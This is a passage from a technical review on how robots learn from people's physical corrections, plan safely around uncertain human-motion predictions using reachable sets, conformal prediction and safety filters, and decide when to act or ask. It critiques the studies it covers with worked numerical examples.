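Losey and colleagues reduced unintended learning by having the robot update the weight of only one feature at a time. If a push lowers a mug a lot and tilts it a little, the robot changes only the weight on height. But the rule always picks a feature, so the robot can't conclude that the person meant none of them. If height is its only feature, the robot still learns to move lower from the woman's sideways push. Learning is also slow when the person wants to change several things at once.

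Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, take their approach from control theory. They treat the estimated weights as a moving point, and ask which pushes will bring it closer to the true weights θ*. If e = θ* − θ is the current error and g is the direction of the update, the error shrinks when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

For a single weight with an error of 1, this means the step αg must be between 0 and 2. If somebody pushes too hard and the step is 2.5, the new error is −1.5, which is larger than before and in the opposite direction. The person then has to push back, and the arm can swing between approaching an object and avoiding it.

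StROL adds a correction from a neural network to the update, so that more pushes meet this condition. The network trains in advance on simulated people whose pushes are noisy and whose preferences the designer considers likely. As a result, pushes that differ only slightly tend to teach the robot the same thing. The researchers keep the correction no larger than the original update. Otherwise, it could pull the robot towards the preferences the designer considered likely and prevent a person from teaching the robot anything unusual.

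In a study with 12 people, StROL led to lower regret than either the one-feature rule or the method of Bobu and colleagues, and people spent less time correcting the arm. With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few pushes. However, the robot's features covered everything people had to teach, so the study did not test how the methods handle missing features. StROL had also trained on the preferences for two of the three tasks. In simulations of a robot arm, StROL did no better than the alternatives when its assumptions about people's preferences were wrong. Mehta and colleagues rightly point out that the method of Bobu and colleagues may learn nothing from somebody whose pushes are very noisy.

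### When people push

All these methods learn from what a push changed. The timing of a push is also informative, and two studies from Yale University have examined it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used recordings of 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising an arm that put blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

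The researchers trained a network to predict when a person would intervene, using seven measures of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. It predicted interventions better than a version that used only a Boltzmann measure of the motion's efficiency. This suggests that people react to several aspects of an arm's motion that a robot using the standard Boltzmann model would miss.

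The network can also help to infer the goal. For each possible goal, it gives the probability that a person with that goal would have stepped in at that moment. Combining this probability with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it gave better estimates of the goal than the grip and movement alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections in the last tenth of the path. When they included those, the combined method did worse. Timing did not help once people had let go, because they usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing is therefore useful for guessing the goal earlier, which could let the arm start helping before the person has finished moving it. However, many people intervened only when the arm had almost finished its path, which leaves little to gain from an earlier guess.

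In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald turned 876 of these corrections into comparisons. They assumed the person liked the arm's behaviour less and less until they intervened, so each moment before the push counted as better than the next. They also assumed each moment of the corrected path was better than the corresponding moment of the path the arm would have taken. One network learned from the comparisons between moments before the push, and another from the comparisons between the two paths after it.

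The comparisons after the push were more useful for inferring the goal, while those before it were better for predicting how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Using both networks worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. This approach assumes only that the correction is better than what the arm was about to do, which is more realistic than assuming that somebody grabbing a moving arm will correct it ideally. It still describes the arm's motion with a fixed set of features, so a robot using it can misread a push made for a reason those features don't capture. Neither study used these methods to control a robot.

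### What kind of push was it?

Sometimes a person pushes a robot arm to make it slow down, stop or do something else that no change to its preference weights would express. *TATIC*, which classifies brief pushes by what the operator wants, distinguishes five types. "Guide" bends the next part of the path, "yield" enlarges the zone the arm must avoid, "slow" reduces its speed, "stop" makes it hold its position, and "switch" sends it to a different target. The pushes in its data lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds. The network uses how the force changes during the push, where on the arm the contact is, and how the push lines up with the possible targets.

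The network measures the direction of a push relative to the arm's movement, so a push against the direction of travel gives the same reading anywhere in the room. When the researchers rearranged the workspace, the network's score fell only from 0.904 to 0.871. The score of a version that used fixed room coordinates fell from 0.889 to 0.614.

The network most often confused "guide" with "yield", since people push sideways for both. If a person means "yield" and wants the arm to keep out of an area, but the arm interprets the push as "guide", it will move aside for part of its path and may come back later. The opposite mistake makes the arm avoid an area it could have used, which takes extra time. A "guide" response changes only a limited stretch of the path and not the end point, so a push misread as "guide" does not alter the rest of the task the way a wrong preference weight can.

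TATIC has no category for a push that has none of these five meanings, so it has the same problem as a robot with a missing feature. It also does not adapt to how individual people push. In tests, it recognised 88.9% of the pushes that meant "stop", so about one in nine got some other response. Someone working beside the arm would still need a separate emergency stop.

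## How can a robot plan safely when its prediction may be wrong?

When a robot arm may have misread a person, its planner must choose which of the person's possible movements to guard against. Guarding against all of them keeps the person safe but may leave the arm with no allowed path, while guarding only against the predicted movements can put the arm in the person's way if the prediction is wrong. Researchers have developed several methods between these extremes, and each method's guarantee depends on an assumption about people.

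### Guarding against every movement

The most cautious planner avoids the person's whole reachable set, which is every position they could occupy within a given time under stated limits on their movement. It doesn't use the person's intention, so a wrong guess about it can't make the planner unsafe. If a hand moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, after 0.5 s it is within 0.8 m of where it started. That sphere has a volume of 2.1 m³ and covers most of a workbench. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses the higher limit of 2.0 m/s from the safety standard ISO 13855, which almost doubles the volume.

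The person's reachable set is smaller if the robot can stop quickly, because the robot only has to look ahead until it has stopped. For example, if a hand moves at 1.6 m/s, an arm that stops within 0.2 s only has to allow for 0.32 m of hand movement. Thumm and colleagues build on a system called SARA shield, which at every step checks a short plan made up of one step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. If the arm would stay clear of the person's reachable set until it stopped, the robot carries out the step. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed, which also ends in a stop. The person may still bump into the arm, but only after it has stopped.

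This guarantee fails if the sensors lose track of the person or if the person moves faster than the limit, perhaps because they trip. Over longer times, the set also becomes too large to plan around. Someone walking at 0.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.6 m of their starting point by the end of a six-second plan. The robot may then find no acceptable path and stand still, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

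### Ignoring only very unlikely movements

Bajcsy, Bansal, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, proposed a middle course. Their robot uses its intention model only to rule out actions the person is very unlikely to take. It treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and avoids everywhere they could lead. Ratner (2022), in *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, describes the method in detail. It works roughly as follows:

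1. Start from the person's current position x and the robot's current belief b about their goal.
2. Calculate the probability of each action u by averaging over the goals: p(u | x, b) = Σ_θ P(u | x; θ) b(θ).
3. Keep every action whose probability is at least a threshold δ.
4. For each action kept, work out where the person would then be, and what the robot would believe after seeing them take it.
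5. Repeat from each new position and belief until the end of the prediction, and avoid every position reached.

The robot has to update its belief in step 4 because a person's second movement usually serves the same goal as their first. If it used its current belief throughout, it would predict as if the person picked a new goal at every step.

When the person at the bench reaches for the unknown object C, each movement towards it has a likelihood of 0.06 under A and 0.02 under B. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the first movement has a probability of 4%. With the threshold δ at 2%, the robot keeps this movement in its prediction. After that imagined movement, its belief in A would be 75%, which gives the second movement a probability of 5%. The third has a probability of 5.6%, so the whole path to C stays in the prediction. All three together have a probability of only about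 1 in 9,000, so a planner that ignored any position with a probability below 1% would have treated the space around C as free. With δ at 5%, the robot would discard the first movement and leave the person unprotected.

At δ = 0, the method gives the full reachable set. Raising δ frees more space but makes the method rely more on the intention model, and an overconfident model can undo the protection. In the earlier example with three possible actions, a model with β = 10 gave the second-best action a probability of 0.0045%. A 2% threshold would keep only the best action in that case, but would keep all three if β were 0.05. Ratner suggests combining the method with an online estimate of model confidence, but leaves that to future work.

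The researchers tested three predictors on simulated walkers. One predicted the full reachable set, another was an ordinary Bayesian predictor, and the third used the new method with δ set to 0.02. The last two were given two possible goals. A prediction counted as accurate only if it contained the person's true position throughout the period it covered. When people walked to one of the given goals with varying amounts of randomness, the new method stayed highly accurate. Its predictions filled about 45% of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian predictor's. The researchers also tested seven goals and seven obstacles that were missing from the model. The further people strayed from the modeled behavior, the more the Bayesian predictor's accuracy fell, while the new method remained more accurate.

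They then tested a real wheeled robot with a pedestrian whose goal lay midway between the two goals in the robot's model. With the Bayesian predictor, the robot collided with the pedestrian. With the full reachable set, it planned such a wide detour that it left the test area. With the new method, it changed course early and reached its goal without a collision. This was only one scenario, and a fairly easy one for the new method, because the model treats walking between the two goals as fairly likely whichever goal the person has. A person who suddenly turned back would be a harder test.

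The method also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to track every belief it might hold and every position the person might reach. The computation grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Modeling a walker with two goals takes three dimensions, two for position and one for belief, and a reaching arm would take more.

### Sizing the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the safety margin from how wrong the robot's predictions have been before. Suppose a robot predicts where a hand will be in half a second, and has recorded the size of its error on 99 independent occasions. If it can accept missing the hand 10% of the time, it sorts the errors and uses the 90th smallest as the radius around its next prediction. In general, with k past errors and an accepted miss rate δ, it uses the error with rank

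⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. (This δ is a miss rate, not the threshold in the previous method.)

If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the radius. This holds for any predictor, even a neural network that nobody understands, although a poor predictor produces a large radius.

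Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to whole paths. To keep the chance of any miss over T steps below δ, they allow each step a miss rate of δ/T. With 20 steps and an overall rate of 5%, each step gets 0.25%, and with 2,000 recorded paths, each step's radius is the 1,996th smallest error at that step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the regions contained everyone's true positions at every step in 498 of 500 tests, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. The margins were probably larger than necessary because a predictor that is wrong at one step tends to be wrong at the next, whereas dividing the rate by T allows for the case where no two misses occur in the same run.

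Their guarantee also requires the planner to find an acceptable path at every step. They tested the planner on a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians, and it broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs, within the acceptable 5%. This result is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem because they relaxed the method to make it work. They divided the miss rate by 30 rather than by the 60 steps in each run because they had too little data. For each prediction distance, they used the smallest radius they had found at any time in the run. They also let the planner exceed the constraint slightly when it had to.

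Low miss rates require a lot of data. A 1% rate requires at least 99 past errors, and with exactly 99, the radius equals the largest one. Recordings of people are expensive, and designers normally have to set some aside for measuring errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that learns from examples of safe and unsafe states and doesn't need a separate set.

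A 10% miss rate is also an average over people. The rate would still be 10% if the robot's region always contained nine people out of ten and always missed the tenth, who might have a tremor.

### When people no longer match the data

The ranking argument no longer holds when the robot meets people unlike those in its data. Suppose the chance of a large prediction error falls exponentially with its size, and a factory hires new workers for whom the robot's errors are 50% larger. A radius that used to miss 10% of the time would miss 22%. Robust conformal prediction enlarges the radius to cover every population within a chosen statistical distance of the original one. But to choose that distance, a designer has to know how different the new people will be.

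The robot's own behaviour can also change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it doesn't, but acknowledge that this assumption may fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. Suppose an arm's safety margin is based on recordings of people working alone. When the arm passes close to someone's hand, they flinch, and its prediction is wrong. The designers record people flinching and use the new data to enlarge the margin. The arm then stays further away and people stop flinching, so the margin is larger than it needs to be, but shrinking it makes them flinch again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the robot's behaviour depends on the data and also changes it.

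Researchers disagree about whether caution makes this better or worse. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) argues that the effect is usually small when a robot keeps a conservative distance, because people then have little reason to react. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, points out that people also respond to caution. Both could be right, depending on the setting. A pedestrian may ignore a car that brakes early, but an assembly worker who learns that a robot arm always gives way may start reaching across its path.

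The proposed remedies alternate between planning and calibration. Binny's method does this until the two converge, which they do under stated conditions. In simulations with two or three agents, it improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a robot that simulates how people would react to its latest plan, sets its margins from those simulations, and plans again. This method no longer assumes that people don't react to the robot, but it does assume that the simulator predicts their reactions correctly, so a wrong human model becomes a problem again.

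Another approach, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the margin according to how accurate the robot's earlier predictions were. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting prediction regions to decide which actions a robot's planner may consider. However, the guarantee applies over the long run. The robot may need an impractical amount of experience with people to reach it, and many misses in the meantime would be unsafe for a person beside the robot.

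### A test on a robot arm

Thumm and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a real robot arm in 2026. Cameras track 13 of the person's joints, and a network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The researchers divide each past error by the uncertainty estimated at the time, then rank the results to set a margin around each new prediction. The margin grows when the estimated uncertainty is higher, for example because something blocks a camera's view. SARA shield then checks the arm's plan against the regions within these margins instead of the full reachable set.

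On recorded human movement, the median region had a volume of 0.090 m³, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 m³ for a region that assumed people could move at 2.0 m/s in any direction. The researchers had set the miss rate, the chance that a given joint is outside its region at a given time step, to 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate was 1.6 in 10,000. They calibrated the regions on half of one person's recordings and tested them on another person's, so a difference between the two people may explain the excess. In 1.3% of predictions, at least one joint was outside its region at some point.

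A region that misses a joint only matters if the arm then hits the person. To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers calculated

dangerous failures per hour ≤ checks per hour × P(miss) × P(contact | miss)

The arm makes 900,000 checks an hour. To estimate the last term, the researchers took the predictions that had missed and replayed them 265 billion times in simulation, with the person at random positions around a moving arm. Four replays ended in a dangerous contact. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers estimated a rate of no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in a million hours, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. Regions based on the network's own uncertainty, without conformal calibration, led to 24,722 dangerous contacts and far exceeded that limit.

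The result depends heavily on how close the person works to the arm. In the simulation, the person was in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone always in its path would face a rate about 26 times higher, well above the limit. The recorded people were also not responding to the arm, so the test leaves out reactions such as flinching. The researchers acknowledge that a low failure rate is not enough for certification, partly because their system has no backup hardware.

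The system is also designed to detect inputs unlike its training data. When it rejects a camera image, it uses the pose it had predicted earlier instead. Reusing predictions reduced interruptions by 24% and made the predictions only 1.9% less accurate, but the conformal guarantee does not cover the reused ones. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of the 436 misses, so most misses occurred on movements the system did not flag as unfamiliar.

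In trials, the real arm always stopped before the person could reach it. Each prediction took about 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels more than 10 cm in that time. The researchers have not yet guaranteed that the system always responds quickly enough.

### Overriding an unsafe plan

A safety filter separates the robot's final safety check from its guess about a person. Any planner can control the robot, however wrong its model, and the filter replaces an action only if that action could leave the robot with no way to stay safe. The designer then has to make assumptions about people only in the filter.

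*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a filter that assumes people will do something reasonable to avoid an accident. A filter that guarded against a driver who was trying to crash would have to keep a very large distance from everyone. The designer chooses a backup action for the robot, such as braking gradually, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking at least half as hard while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

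Before each step, the filter works out where the robot's intended action would lead. It then calculates every situation that could follow if the robot started its backup action and the person took any of their own backup actions. If none of these involves a collision and both end up at rest, the filter allows the intended action. Otherwise the robot takes its backup action, which the previous check showed to be safe. Inala and colleagues prove that this works indefinitely, as long as people prioritize avoiding an accident, expect that the robot might brake, and take one of their backup actions when they can't otherwise be sure of safety.

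They tested the filter in simulated driving with a controller that ignored people and headed straight for its goal. With simulated people, the filtered car was safe in all 100 runs and only slightly slower than without the filter. With 18 real people driving the other car by keyboard, it still had some collisions. A conventional planner that tried to predict and avoid the other car was somewhat safer but much slower. A more cautious filter setting would probably have done better, because the researchers had made the filter as aggressive as possible without hitting the simulated people and had encouraged the real drivers to race for their goals. But the proof holds only for people who behave as assumed, which some of these drivers evidently did not.

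One reason may be that the filter's check assumes the person starts braking at once. Someone moving at 1.6 m/s who takes a quarter of a second to react covers 0.4 m before braking. At a workbench, someone may be looking at a part and not see the arm at all.

The backup action also has to suit the situation. In one test, Inala and colleagues replaced immediate braking with a backup that first drove clear of an intersection. The car was always safe with simulated people and never stopped in the intersection, though it took slightly longer. A robot arm holding somebody up likewise needs an alternative to stopping or letting go. If a filter can't prevent contact, it may still be able to limit how hard the robot hits. One version of SARA shield, for example, allows contact at low energy.

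### Planning with the filter in mind

A filter keeps people safe from a bad plan, but it can make the robot very inefficient. A planner that doesn't account for the filter keeps choosing actions that the filter overrides, often with hard braking. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that anticipates these overrides.

Suppose a short path past a person would save a robot arm 2 seconds, but there is a 30% chance that the person will move and the filter will stop the arm for 10 seconds. Stops would add 3 seconds on average, so the longer path is better. If the chance were 10%, they would add 1 second on average, and the short path would be better. A planner that ignores the filter would take the short path in both cases, because it counts only the 2 seconds saved.

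SHARP estimates these chances with a Boltzmann model, inferring the person's intention and β as it goes. It builds a tree of possible futures, including what the robot would learn from each human action and where the filter would intervene, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Solving each tree of up to 70 points took 60 milliseconds on average.

Hu and colleagues tested their planner, SHARP, in simulations of highway overtaking and an intersection, each with 50 human drivers recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. All the planners used the same filter, which guards against everything the other driver could physically do. SHARP performed at least 16% better on average than a planner designed to avoid collisions without accounting for the filter. In one run, the other driver moved towards the right lane. SHARP stayed behind in the left lane and overtook once there was room,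 while the other planner triggered the filter repeatedly.

In this design, a wrong guess about the driver's intention delays the robot but doesn't affect the filter's protection, because the filter never uses the guess. SHARP assumes that the other driver doesn't react to the robot, but it outperformed the other planner even against simulated drivers who did. The filter assumes accurate sensing, which the researchers acknowledge is often unrealistic.

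The methods fail with different people. For someone working beside an arm, examples might be:

| What the robot guards against | What it assumes about the person | Someone who breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The full reachable set | They stay below a speed limit | Someone who trips and falls towards the arm |
| All sufficiently likely actions | The model gives each of their actions a probability of at least δ | Someone who snatches their hand back from a hot part |
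| A conformal region | Predictions of their movements are no worse than those in the data | A new worker with an unusual way of reaching |
| Any reasonable backup action | They notice the danger and respond in time | Someone looking the other way |

A designer can combine these methods. SHARP, for example, uses a detailed human model for the plan and a worst-case model for the filter. An arm could plan with conformal regions while its filter checked the full reachable set over the fraction of a second the arm needs to stop. The filter would protect the last three people in the table, provided they stayed below the speed limit, but the arm would still have to slow down or wait whenever someone came close.

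### How quickly can a robot's belief change?

When a robot updates its model while it works, a plan that suits its current belief may not suit the belief it holds a second later. In 2021, Bajcsy and colleagues used a method to work out how long a robot might stay uncertain. The same method can also show which beliefs the robot could reach and how soon. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), from the same line of work, noted that reachability could be used to analyse models that change with data.

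The calculation works backwards from every situation in which the robot has learned what it needs to, for example when it is 90% sure of the person's goal. It finds the situations from which the robot could reach one of these after one more observation, then after two, and so on. Depending on the question, it assumes that the person acts in either the most revealing or the most confusing way.

At the bench, three clear movements towards A took the robot from even odds to 95% sure of A. If those are the most revealing movements a person can make, a robot that starts out 95% sure of B needs six of them to become 90% sure of A. At ten observations a second, this takes 0.6 seconds, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time. Better sensors can't make the robot learn faster than this, so its plan has to keep the person safe in some other way until it has corrected its prediction.

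Bajcsy and colleagues applied the same idea to detecting a wrong model. In a simulated bookstore, a robot expects people to walk to the door and has to notice when someone is going somewhere else. It observes the person every 0.45 seconds and starts with an even chance that its model is wrong. Even when the person moves in the most revealing way, the robot needs two to six observations, or 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, to become 90% sure. It is quickest in the open space near the door, where someone can walk away from the door, and slower in a cramped corner, where people have to move in much the same way wherever they are going. At the simulation's walking speed of 0.6 m/s, a person could walk 1.6 m before the robot became 90% sure that its model was wrong. The researchers recommend extra caution around people in cramped places, and allowing more time if the robot starts out confident in its model.

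An upper limit on learning time requires an assumption about how people act, because someone who could do anything might zigzag and keep the robot uncertain. For the car turning left at an intersection, Bajcsy and colleagues considered only actions that a driver with a given goal would take with a probability of at least 0.27. The resulting limit was most useful when the robot started with the wrong belief. In that case, the cars overlapped by 1.55 m on average with the rule-of-thumb commitment time, but stayed 0.54 m apart with the calculated time. A driver who took less likely actions could still keep the robot uncertain beyond the limit.

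The same analysis can help designers choose a robot's initial assumptions about a person. In another simulation, the robot learned how much weight, from 0 to 1, a pedestrian gave to keeping away from obstacles relative to reaching their goal. If the robot started at 0.9, it took about 4.7 seconds to learn that the true value was 0.1, because even a pedestrian who cared mostly about reaching their goal had to walk around the obstacles in their way. If it started at 0.25, it could learn any other value in under 2.2 seconds. Without this analysis, a designer might choose 0.9 because it seems more cautious.

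These examples involved a person's position and one or two unknown quantities. A robot arm that learns several preference weights from pushes would need a much larger calculation, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave to future work the approximations that might make it feasible.

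## When should a robot hedge, wait or ask instead of acting on its best guess?

Every precaution against a wrong guess takes time or interrupts the person, so a robot needs a way to decide when a precaution is worth it. Suppose the robot at the bench believes that the person is reaching for object A, and it wants to pick up B itself. If it acts on this belief and is right, it loses nothing. If the person wants B, the arm and the hand collide, at a cost of 100. The robot could instead take a slow, neutral route that stays clear of both objects, which costs 15 whatever the person wants. It could also ask, which costs 6 and, for now, always gets a true answer. (These costs are illustrative.)

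| Choice | Cost if the person wants A | Cost if they want B | Expected cost if A is 95% likely | Expected cost if A is 80% likely | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on A | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow neutral route | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that averages over its belief compares expected penalties. Acting has an expected penalty of 100 times the chance of error, and asking has a penalty of 6, so asking is better once the chance of error exceeds 6%. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000, that threshold would drop to 0.6%. If the penalty were only 10, the robot should never ask, because even a coin toss between A and B would have an expected penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for asking.

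The worst-case loss and the largest regret are the same here, because a robot that knew what the person wanted would have no loss. They can differ when some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that when the person wants B, the loss is 90 even for a robot that knows this, 95 for the neutral route, 96 for asking and 100 for acting on A. A robot that minimises its worst-case loss takes the neutral route, where its loss is 1 lower than if it asked when the person wants B, but 9 higher when they want A. A robot that minimises its largest regret asks, because its regret is then at most 6, compared with 10 for acting on A and 15 for the neutral route.

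All the expected losses depend on the robot's confidence being accurate. Suppose the robot is 95% confident in a guess, but guesses like this one are right only 80% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 5 for acting and 6 for asking, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 20, so the robot has made the worse choice because it was overconfident, even though its decision rule is sound.

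### If the answer may be wrong

People mishear questions and misspeak. If 10% of answers are wrong and the robot always obeys them, the average penalty for asking is 6 + 0.10 × 100 = 16, slightly more than for the neutral route.

The robot can do better by treating the answer as evidence. Suppose it starts out 80% sure of A. If the person says "A", Bayes' rule raises this to 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and the robot acts. If the person says "B", the robot is only 0.18/0.26, or 69%, sure of B, so it takes the neutral route. The average cost is then

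6 + 0.74 × 2.7 + 0.26 × 15 = 11.9

which is better than obeying every answer or never asking. An overconfident robot gets less out of the same answer. If it had started out 95% sure of A, it would still give A a probability of 68% after the person said "B".

### If the robot doubts its own belief

A robot can weight its belief by its confidence in the model behind it. Suppose the model gives A a 95% probability, but the robot allows a 3% chance that the model is useless, in which case A and B are equally likely. The chance that acting on A is a mistake then rises from 5% to 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 6.4%. Acting and asking are so close here that this small increase makes asking the better choice.

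A robot can also guard against the worst plausible case by ignoring only those intentions whose probability falls below a cut-off, as Bajcsy and colleagues do for movements. If a robot is 95% sure that the person intends A and gives B the other 5%, it ignores B and acts when the cut-off is 10%, but considers B and asks when the cut-off is 2%. As with movements, overconfidence can undo this protection.

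Neither rule helps if the person is reaching for object C, which the robot doesn't know about. The expected costs leave C out, and so does the question "A or B?" The best clue is a low β for every hypothesis, as when the person pushes in a way that none of them explains. The robot should then stop, if stopping is safe, and ask an open question.

### When waiting is dangerous

Sometimes a robot can avoid asking by waiting for the person's next movement. After two movements towards A, the robot at the bench is 88% sure, so acting has an expected loss of about 12, compared with 6 for asking. There is a 74% chance that the next movement also points to A, which would make the robot 95% sure and reduce the expected loss from acting to 5. Otherwise it can still ask. Waiting for one more movement therefore gives an average loss of about 5.3 before counting the delay, and is worthwhile if the delay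 adds less than 0.7.

During contact, a delay can do far more harm. Suppose a robot arm is helping someone out of a chair and estimates an 80% chance that they want to keep rising and a 20% chance that they want to sit back down. If the person is losing their balance, holding still for the two seconds a question takes might carry a penalty of 30. Asking then has a total penalty of 36, compared with only 20 for acting on the best guess. Questions are more useful before contact, when the robot can still keep its distance. Once it is holding someone, it needs a response that is tolerable whatever the person intends, and designers have to choose that response in advance.

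### Robots that ask for help

Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, built a robot that compares the expected value of acting with that of asking a question. It uses what a person says and where they point to estimate the probability that they mean each candidate object. The value of acting is the probability of the likeliest object times the reward for success. The value of asking is the average value of acting after a yes-or-no answer, minus a penalty for asking. In one trial, the robot gave two bottles probabilities of 54% and 41%. The method drops unlikely candidates, which raises these to 57% and 43%. A question that separates the bottles is then worth asking if the penalty is less than 43% of the reward.

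Asking questions raised the rate of successful planning from 83.3% to 91.7%, which is two more successes in 24 attempts (eight tasks, three attempts each). The method assumes that people always answer correctly. It also gives a wrong action a value of zero instead of a penalty, so a harmless mistake, such as handing over the wrong bottle, counts the same as knocking the bottle onto someone.

The probabilities come partly from a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, and Lu and colleagues did not calibrate its confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which addresses this problem with conformal prediction. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then selects a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.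 The robot acts if the set has one option and asks if it has several. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which.

In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the trials when it could ask for help, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked in 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A robot with a less suitable language model can still meet the target by asking more often. In an office kitchen, switching to GPT-3.5 raised the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help from 67% to 86%.

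The guarantee assumes that people answer faithfully and that the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, whether the robot microwaves the wrong plastic bowl or a metal one. A target of 85% allows errors in 15% of situations. If each error carries a penalty of 100, as at the bench, the average penalty could be 15 per decision, the same as for always taking the neutral route.

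*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to robots that may lack the skill a task requires. The robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model judges which results fit the instruction. If several different results fit, the robot asks what the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from what they do.

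The model tends to be overconfident. Suppose someone says to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten movements the model is judging lead to the right-hand hole. The model then picks that hole without considering that the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the person might mean before it judges the movements. Telling it to reason step by step made it underconfident instead, and some versions asked for clarification almost every time.

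In a task with a cup and two bins, an uncalibrated version of the system improved the robot's success rate by 45 percentage points when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Calibration and questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases, or three trials out of 20. The robot also needed less help than one that asked for an intervention whenever the outputs of its internal models differed. The researchers counted each question as one time step of human effort, which may underestimate the effort of answering.

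### What questions cost people

Several research groups have tried to reduce the burden of questions. *AmbiK*, *PACT* and similar work treat the decision to ask in different ways.

 

According to *AmbiK* (2025), the simplest method is to show a language model examples of when to ask, though this makes the model's decisions hard to inspect. *PACT* (2026) includes prompts that give the model the number of questions the robot has asked that day and its daily limit. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) aims for questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

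Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether people want a robot to confirm what it has understood. Their 32 participants worked across a table from a mobile robot with an arm. For half of them the robot interpreted requests correctly, and for the other half it made plausible mistakes. Within each half, it either asked for confirmation before acting (explicit) or just acted (implicit), which made four groups of eight. Everyone did two tasks simulated with props, a low-severity one (stocking a grocery shelf) and a high-severity one (preparing an injection for a critically ill patient). A second robot made scripted indirect requests so everyone saw the first robot respond to the same ones.

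Participants' sense of mutual understanding depended on whether the robot was right (p < 0.001), with no significant effect of confirmation. For the effort of communicating, the researchers' statistical model gives these estimates in the grocery task, on a log-odds scale where higher means more effort:

| | Robot interprets correctly | Robot interprets wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without confirming | 0 (baseline) | 3.9 |
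| Confirms first | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Confirming seems to add a little effort when the robot is right and save a lot when it is wrong, much as asking does at the bench. The saving is uncertain because the statistical interaction behind it was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The standard error for the effect of confirmation was also only 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people and may mean that the model did not fit properly.

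In the interviews, many participants said they found confirmations of obvious requests tiring in the grocery task, and one wished for "a skip button". In the medical task, participants valued confirmations even when the robot had understood correctly. One participant, whose robot never confirmed and often made mistakes, began checking in advance that it knew which box held the 30 grams of powder. However, six participants said the medical task's higher stakes did not affect how they felt, because they knew it was a simulation.

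Zhang and colleagues recommend that robots ask for confirmation in high-severity tasks, however confident they are. In low-severity tasks, they recommend tolerating occasional mistakes made without confirmation if the person can interrupt. Expected loss alone would not justify confirming every time. If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and the robot has a 99.9% chance of being right, acting has an expected loss of 1, compared with 6 for asking. But people can't see whether the robot's 99.9% is accurate, and a confirmation gives them a chance to check.

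### Getting people to reveal their goals

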